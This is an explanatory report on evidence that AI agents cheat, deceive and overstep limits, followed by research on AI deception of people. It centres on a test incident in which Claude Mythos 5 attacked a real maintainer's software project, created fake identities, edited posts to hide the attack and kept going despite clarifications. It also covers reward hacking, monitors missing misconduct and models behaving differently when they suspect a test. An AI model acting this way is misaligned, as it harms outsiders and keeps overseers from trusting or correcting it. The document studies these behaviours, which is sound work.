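A month after the blackmail experiments, Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at AISI published *Lessons from a Chimp*, a critique of research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that developers didn't intend. The paper compares this research with attempts in the 1970s to teach sign language to apes. Researchers at the time made much of striking moments, such as when the chimpanzee Washoe signed "water" and "bird" near a swan. She could have invented a word for the swan or just named two things she saw. When the psychologist Herbert Terrace studied recordings of another chimpanzee, Nim, he found that many of Nim's signs imitated what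 the trainers had just signed.

Summerfield and colleagues saw the same faults in research on scheming. It relied on anecdotes, often lacked control conditions to show what caused the behaviour, and used words such as "scheming" that imply an intention the experiments hadn't established.

Anecdotes are worth taking seriously because one event can prove that a behaviour is possible. AISI itself later argued that behaviour which was "possible, sustained, and new" deserves attention even before anyone knows how common it is. This justifies an investigation, but a claim that models often or usually behave this way still requires measuring how often they do.

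Some experiments already had controls. In a variant of Anthropic's 2025 study about leaking company documents, models leaked nothing when they faced neither a threat of replacement nor a conflict over goals. Newer work on cheating is much more systematic. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents based on six models. 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat that a reviewer had accepted. Agents were also given a new problem with no teammates' work to copy. Of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record.

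Vaid's experiments address the complaint about controls, but their results also support part of the critique. If seeing one agent cheat is enough to make others do the same, a group of agents that all break the same rule may appear to be conspiring when they are only copying each other, much as Nim copied his trainers.

The objection that these words are loaded is easier to answer for "cheating" than for "scheming". Gray Swan's measure counts what agents did, regardless of what they intended. Someone who orders a bath based on an inaccurate generated picture has been misled, whatever went on inside GPT-5.5. But the reason for a model's behavior matters for predicting what it will do next, because clearer instructions might fix a misunderstanding but would do little to stop a deliberate plan.

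### An attack on a real software project

The most useful test of these criticisms is an incident that AISI discovered on 28 July 2026. Its security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents based on seven models had been trying to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated company network. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent also acted against real people or organisations on the live internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

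In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried a supply-chain attack, planting malicious code in software that the target might use. It searched GitHub, a code-sharing site, for projects that fitted the theme of the exercise, and chose one maintained by a real person with no connection to the exercise. It submitted a malicious change and created several fake identities to press the maintainer to approve it. When someone publicly challenged the change, Mythos 5 edited its earlier posts to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. It also left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and some later agents found and used its accounts.

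The maintainer refused the change, and AISI found no resulting harm. It did say that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented success.

AISI contributed to this behaviour by allowing internet access, switching off the developers' cyber safeguards and giving no instruction against targeting outsiders. An error in some runs also led the agent to conclude that the task had no solution within its scope. But Mythos 5 took similar actions in some runs where it had the instructions it needed. AISI also stressed that no agent broke out of its test environment or attacked AISI's systems, so this wasn't an escape. Mythos 5 was still pursuing the task it had been given.

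### What the replays found

During the attack, Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. If it had mistaken a real person for a simulated one, correcting the mistake should have stopped it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this at AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. On long tasks, software periodically replaces a model's record of its work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and removed misleading words such as "persona". They then inserted up to 16 clarifications that the maintainer was a real, unrelated person and that the internet was real, and let the model continue with simulated tools.

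Mythos 5 continued the attack, or prepared to, in every observed run, even with all 16 clarifications. When researchers instead stopped and asked it about the same situation, about four clarifications were usually enough for it to answer that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" stopped it in 22 of 25 runs, but it attacked in the other three.

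When asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for saying no. In 90% of answers, it cited a project file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such files. In 34%, it argued that the exercise must have a reliable solution and that the maintainer must therefore be part of it. In 12%, it took the date, 2026, as a sign of a simulation. Every clearly invalid reason the researchers found favored the conclusion that let the attack continue.

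Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning, and suspect that training favoured conclusions that help a model finish its task. They acknowledge that their evidence about training is indirect. But plain errors would lead to the other conclusion just as often, and Mythos 5 made more of these mistakes than some less capable models from the same company. A habit of finishing the task by almost any means fits the results better than either a simple mistake or a hidden goal. The fake identities and edited posts did involve planning, but towards a goal that AISI had set.

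To test whether the incident was a fluke, the researchers also ran eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges. Each run began with a summary of failed attempts, and they recorded whether the model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason in its reasoning when it didn't attack |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
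| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

The 0% for GPT-5.5 is less reassuring than the 0% for Opus 5.5, because GPT-5.5 might attack more often if attacking were easier. The 8% for Opus 4.8 may be too low, because the model ran out of space for its reasoning in 153 of 200 runs.

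### Anthropic's assessment

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published on 23 October, the same day as AISI's analysis, confirms that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs (21%). According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026), Anthropic called its model's use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty". In August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) had already named motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task as two causes.

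Simple error also doesn't easily explain the behavior Anthropic described when it released Mythos 5. Anthropic said that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that studies of its internal workings indicated it was aware that these actions crossed a line. Summerfield and colleagues would presumably ask what "aware" means here. At a minimum, the model internally distinguished these actions from permitted ones and still took them.

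In four separate incidents, Claude models got into real systems during tests in which they had wrongly been told that they had no internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for other cases in about 481 million transcripts from the company's tests, training and other internal work. The search flagged 9.2 million transcripts for review by Claude, and found the same four incidents but nothing else of similar severity.

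That suggests serious cases are rare, though the search could have missed some. Järviniemi and colleagues report that Anthropic found its usual monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5 in one of those incidents, because the model's reasoning made its actions look acceptable. An AI reviewer that relies on the same reasoning could make the same mistake. METR has agreed to investigate Anthropic's incidents independently.

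### Which criticisms does the investigation answer?

AISI investigated the July incident by running 225 replays for each of ten models, and 500 of the wider simulated challenges for Mythos 5 alone. These runs make it unreasonable to dismiss the behaviour as a one-off, at least in cybersecurity challenges. They don't show how the same models would behave when booking travel or writing a report.

The replays also had the controls that Summerfield and colleagues wanted, because the task stayed the same while the information about the maintainer changed. This showed that better information changed the model's answers much more than its actions. AISI put its warnings in the summary and did not compare this with putting them in the original instructions, where an employer would normally put such a rule. Kouremetis's results suggest that clear rules at the start would prevent much but not all of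 this behaviour.

The objection about intent is only partly answered. "Motivated reasoning" is a term from human psychology, and Järviniemi and colleagues concede that the motive is hard to analyse. They also relied on the models' written reasoning and answers, which may not reflect what produced the behaviour. They used Claude Opus 5, one of the models they studied, to run the simulations and classify the results.

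### Tests that models recognise

The largest remaining problem is evaluation awareness, meaning that a model may recognise it is being tested. It may then hide bad behaviour. The test can also overstate the danger, because a model that thinks its target is simulated may do things it wouldn't do to a real person.

Both could be happening in AISI's results. Among OpenAI's models, the attack rate rose from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra. But in 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning included the correct statement that the results of its actions were fabricated. Its attack rate could therefore be higher than it would be on a real network, although the attacks broke the limits of the exercise even if everything was simulated.

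In contrast, the rate for Anthropic's models fell from 60% for Mythos 5 to 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and 0% for Opus 5.5. The newer models were also much more likely to suspect that their behaviour was being tested, a possibility Mythos 5 mentioned in only 2% of runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or this awareness explains the improvement. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't separate the two. The improvement may be real, but the 0% result is weak evidence of how Opus 5.5 will behave when it doesn't suspect a test.

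Anthropic's blackmail study showed an early sign of the same problem. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it stated that the scenario was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it stated that the scenario was a test. The model produced those statements itself, and Mythos 5 shows that a statement about what is real can be an excuse for an action as well as a cause of it. The difference therefore doesn't establish that the model behaved better because it believed it was being tested.

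Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to treat bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence even when the model has said that nothing is real. One reason is that a model can be wrong about this, as Mythos 5 was when it said it was in a simulation while attacking a real person. Another is that models sometimes make such statements in ordinary use, in 0.76% of OpenAI's internal traffic by the company's own count.

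### Poor work and misleading reports from the same system

An AI system can mislead users even when it is bad at the task. GPT-5.5 failed at most of the freelance projects, and when it couldn't make a decent 3D model, it delivered a picture that hid the failure. People who think AI capabilities are overstated sometimes find such weaknesses reassuring, since a system that can't finish a bathroom design seems unlikely to deceive anyone, but this case is evidence against that inference.

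Models can cheat because they have failed at a task. The models in Kouremetis's study passed 41.5% of the challenges under ordinary instructions but solved only 26.1% without cheating, so more than a third of their apparent successes came from cheating. Mythos 5 turned to a stranger's software project after failing to find another way into the network.

Mythos 5's limited abilities reduced the damage in some of AISI's runs. It gave up on some attacks because it couldn't set up an email account or get past a test meant to keep out automated users. A more capable model with the same habits might have continued. But capability doesn't make a model dishonest, since GPT-6.2 Astra is one of the strongest models available and had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's test. An employer who sees an agent do poor work therefore has no reason to assume that its reports are honest, and has to check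 both the work and the reports.

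## How well can AI deceive people?

AI output can fail as paid work and still deceive someone, because paid work has to satisfy an expert who inspects it, while a deception only has to get past its target. A client who pays for a 3D model will open the file and use it, and may refuse it over one serious fault. Someone who gets a text message that seems to come from a bank may look at it for a few seconds on a phone. GPT-5.5's fake bathroom render, described earlier, was useless as a design but could have fooled a client who saw only the picture.

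A deceiver can also tolerate far more failures than an employer can. In July 2026, the best agent did acceptable work on about 16% of freelance projects, which is too unreliable for most employers. But a fraudster who sends 100,000 messages and fools one recipient in a thousand has 100 victims, and most of the others just delete the message.

In other respects, deception is harder than professional work. A client wants the project to succeed and supplies the files for it, while the target of a fraud may be suspicious, ask something only the person being impersonated would know, or hang up and call the bank. Some frauds also need a consistent story over several weeks. We can therefore infer little about how well AI deceives people from its low scores on professional work, and researchers have to test deception separately.

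### Passing as human

In the Turing test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, an interrogator exchanges text messages with a person and a machine and tries to work out which is which. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) reports 1,023 games with 126 students and 158 paid online participants. In each game, the interrogator talked to the person and the machine at the same time for up to five minutes. The researchers told GPT-4.5 to act as an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang.

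Interrogators chose this version of GPT-4.5 over the real person in 73% of games. Guessing would produce 50%, so they found the model more convincing than the people it competed with. Much of this success depended on the persona. When GPT-4.5 was given only the aim, the rules and some background, such as recent news, interrogators chose it in 36% of games. They chose ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, in 23%, partly because some didn't expect an AI to be so rude.

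| Test | AI | Length | AI chosen as the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Bergen, first studies | GPT-4.5 with persona | Up to 5 minutes | 73% |
| Jones and Bergen, first studies | GPT-4.5 without persona | Up to 5 minutes | 36% |
| Jones and Bergen, repeat | GPT-5 with persona | 15 minutes | 59% |
| Finnish test, May 2026 | ChatGPT 5.2 | 30 to 100 minutes | 44% (8% undecided) |

The median five-minute game had only eight messages. That is enough for small talk, the most common approach, but not for testing whether a story stays consistent over time. Interrogators did best when they typed nonsense or told the other side to ignore its instructions, which few people would do to a new acquaintance. However, unlike someone who meets a stranger online, interrogators knew that one of their two chat partners was a machine and could compare them side by side.

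The 15-minute repeat suggests that the result doesn't depend on participants being rushed. GPT-5's 59% is lower than GPT-4.5's 73%, but the two tests differed in both model and length. Llama 3.1 was tested at both lengths with the same persona, and its rate among online participants fell from 65% to 56%, a difference that could be due to chance.

In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) expected a model to do worse in Finnish, which is rarer in training data and has a spoken form very different from the written one. But judges identified the human in only 17 of 36 games. With so few games, their true accuracy could be anywhere from about 32% to 63%. Judges did worst when they relied on language, because they took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human. A typical judge asked only about five questions, and the games were long partly because each participant also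 had to answer another judge's questions.

AI speech was still easier to recognise at the start of 2026. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), a test with spoken dialogues, human judges were correct about 73% of the time.

Posing as a particular person to a friend is a different task, and it matters more for many frauds. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) gave an AI system ten years of one researcher's messages and had it imitate the researcher in chats with 20 friends and colleagues. These acquaintances picked the real researcher over the system in 13 of 20 rounds, which isn't distinguishable from guessing. The study covers only one person, and its rules banned questions that a suspicious relative could ask, such as one about a birthday gift they had given the researcher.

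### Changing people's minds

Persuasion can rely on true facts, but it becomes deceptive when the persuader makes false claims or hides its purpose. Experiments have examined both kinds of deception.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 19 models could persuade nearly 77,000 British adults in conversations about political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and shifted ratings about 9.4 points further than in a control group. This figure measures movement along the scale, not the percentage of people who changed sides.

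The researchers also measured what made the models more persuasive:

| Change | Effect on persuasion |
|---|---|
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | From 8.3 to 10.6 points |
| Selecting the most persuasive of several replies, small open model | From about 6 to 9 points |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | About 1.6 points more |
| Giving the model personal information about the participant | About 0.4 points more |

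Tailoring arguments to each person, one of the most common fears about AI propaganda, had the smallest effect. The models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims, and those claims were often less accurate. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to rely on information, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

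The false claims may be a by-product of making so many claims. When the researchers told a Llama model to invent information, it became slightly less accurate but no more persuasive. A model restricted to true claims might therefore persuade almost as well, so banning lies might not prevent AI persuasion.

Listeners are poor at noticing when a persuader's claims are false. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were false and listeners' feeling that their partner had lied or made things up. In the same study, models moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite debaters, four of whom were world champions. The models wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited a model to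 human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against the AI.

AI's persuasive effects fade over time. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the study with debaters, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points immediately after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later, when the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A shift of 1.9 points is small, but it is remarkable that any effect of one chat lasted that long.

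Attitudes are also a poor guide to what people will do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) measured whether participants signed a real petition with their name and email address. Conversations with AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The models and strategies that changed attitudes most weren't the ones that produced the most signatures. Much of the effect came from people who already supported the cause, so the AI was often prompting them to act on a view they already held.

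### Does AI persuasion work outside paid experiments?

In nearly all of these experiments, researchers paid people to complete the conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied people using a chatbot for their own purposes. They built a chatbot with the usual features, such as web search, and recruited 3,160 American voters. After four weeks of ordinary use, one group's chatbot began arguing against each user's view on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. Another group used an unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

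| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for a $1,500 monthly payment | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

The one-point change could be zero, since its confidence interval runs from −1.6 to 3.7. The main obstacle was that the chatbot had few chances to raise the topic. The researchers chose a topic that touches on work, money and AI, and later added prompts to talk about the economy, but the chatbot still raised the topic in only about 3.4% of conversations. Forty percent of the group never encountered it.

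The estimated effect was still only 0.068 among people who did receive the argument, so rarity doesn't fully explain why the effect was small. A passing remark is probably much less persuasive than a conversation devoted to the subject. The hidden persuasion also hurt the provider, because users rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

This is the best evidence for the sceptical view of AI persuasion. Few people discuss politics with a chatbot. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis in which elections or voting came up in about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026. But the researchers deliberately gave the chatbot in their study mild instructions and didn't train it to persuade. A company with millions of users might also care about an effect too small to matter in any one conversation.

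The result is weaker evidence about fraud. A fraudster chooses the subject and writes first, while a company that secretly promotes a policy has to wait for the subject to come up. Someone who believes they have found a partner or a good investment may be happy to talk for weeks. The average effect also matters less to a fraudster, who can make a living from the few people who respond.

### Fake images, voices and videos

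The review *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024) combined 56 papers on whether people can recognise deepfakes, AI-generated media that look or sound real. Average accuracy was about 55.5%, with a confidence interval from 49% to 62%, so people weren't clearly better than guessing. The studies used older generators, so the figure is mainly of historical use.

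*DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) used seven video generators released between July 2025 and March 2026. Volunteers, mostly technical students, watched silent five-second clips of one person speaking. They correctly identified 76.0% of the real videos and 52.6% of the fakes.

The volunteers did better than the researchers suggest when they describe 52.6% as barely above chance. The volunteers called 52.6% of the fake videos fake, but only 24% of the real ones. People who couldn't tell the difference would have called about the same share of each fake. With equal numbers of real and fake clips, the volunteers' overall accuracy was about 64%.

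Detection rates varied widely between generators. Volunteers caught 76.5% of the videos from Grok Imagine 1.0 but 47.5% of those from Google's Veo 3.1. They caught 25.2% of the videos that the open model LTX 2.3 generated from the first frame of a real video, which is what we would expect if they saw no difference. Automated detectors were better than people at spotting that model's videos, but several did no better than chance across the whole collection.

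In ordinary use, the share of videos that are fake also matters. This share is called the base rate. The table applies the volunteers' results to three possible base rates:

| Share of videos that are fake | Chance that a video people call fake is fake | Chance that a video people call real is fake |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 69% | 38% |
| 10% | 20% | 6% |
| 1% | 2% | 0.6% |

If one video in a hundred is fake, about 98% of the videos that people call fake will be real. Telling everyone to be more suspicious could therefore discredit a lot of genuine footage. Suspicion could still make sense for a rare, high-stakes decision, such as whether to send money after a video call, because a second call to check takes little effort.

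Fakes online could be easier or harder to catch than those in the test because people view them under different conditions. The volunteers knew to look for fakes and could replay each clip up to ten times, while someone scrolling on a phone usually isn't looking for fakes and won't replay a clip. But the test clips were silent and lasted only five seconds, so the volunteers had no clues from the voice, the rest of the video or the account that posted it. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May* (2026) adds that people online can discuss a suspicious picture, and a group may notice what one person misses.

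People did much better with portraits, though these came from older generators. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), people averaged 85% on a mix of real photos and portraits made with ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3. Claude Fable 5 caught all 132 of the AI portraits but recognised only 77.3% of the real photos. A detector that catches every fake can therefore still raise many false alarms when nearly all the pictures are real.

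The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which people mistook an AI voice clone for the real speaker in 80% of cases. It also notes that fakes combining video, sound and text seem easier to detect than fakes using only text or sound. An impostor may therefore deceive people more easily by phone than by video call.

### Fraud

Experiments show that AI can write effective scam messages. In 2024, Fred Heiding and colleagues sent 101 volunteers phishing emails, which try to lure people into clicking a link. Generic emails got 12% of recipients to click. Emails by human experts got 54%, as did emails that an AI system based on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet researched and wrote by itself.

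AI only matched the experts, so its main advantage was lower labour costs. If an expert needs half an hour to research and write each email, a thousand emails take 500 hours. A fraudster who can already hire cheap labour gains less from AI than one working alone. A click also doesn't always lead to a loss, because the victim may notice the false website or the bank may stop the payment.

Deepfakes can deceive even people who suspect fraud. In the best-known case, in early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong received a message about a secret transaction and suspected phishing. A video call with deepfakes of senior colleagues convinced the employee, who then transferred about $25 million. The fraud would probably have failed if the employee had phoned one of those colleagues on a known number.

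Total fraud losses are much harder to connect to AI. Americans told the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center that they lost $16.6 billion in 2024, a third more than in 2023, but the number of complaints fell slightly, from about 880,000 to 860,000. If AI had mainly led to more cheap scams, we might have expected more complaints instead of larger losses, though many victims never report a fraud. Investment fraud, much of it involving cryptocurrency, accounted for $6.6 billion, and such schemes were already widespread before chatbots could write a convincing message.

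The FBI sorted those losses by type of crime, so its figures don't show how much involved AI. Victims often can't tell whether a person or a model wrote to them. Even a complete list of frauds that used AI would overstate AI's contribution, because some of the same criminals would have succeeded with a human writer or caller. To isolate AI's effect, researchers would need to compare similar fraud operations with and without it, for example by using seized records. The experiments are good evidence that AI can help a fraudster, but they can't be used to estimate AI's share of the losses.

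### Deceiving for someone else and deceiving on its own account

In all these experiments and frauds, a person wanted the deception to happen. Jones and Bergen told GPT-4.5 to convince the interrogator that it was human, and Velez and colleagues told their chatbot to hide its aim. The results therefore measure how well AI can deceive people, but not how likely it is to do so without being asked.

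A model could still use this ability to deceive people for reasons of its own. GPT-4.5 needed a persona that researchers had written, but in the Finnish test, ChatGPT 5.2 played a role that it had largely written for itself after reading the same description of the game as the human participants. A newer model may therefore be able to plan a convincing act with little help beyond being told the goal.

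Claude Mythos 5 chose to use false identities when it attacked a real software project. It had not been told to deceive anyone, though it was still pursuing AISI's task. The maintainer who refused its change inspected the work, as a client would, and had good reason to be careful about what went into the software.

An AI system trying to mislead its developers would face similar scrutiny, because developers can read its logs, repeat its experiments and question several copies separately. A person in a five-minute chat can't do any of this. These checks protect developers only if they carry them out. A reviewer who reads only the model's summary is closer to the listeners in the persuasion experiments, who couldn't tell which claims were false.
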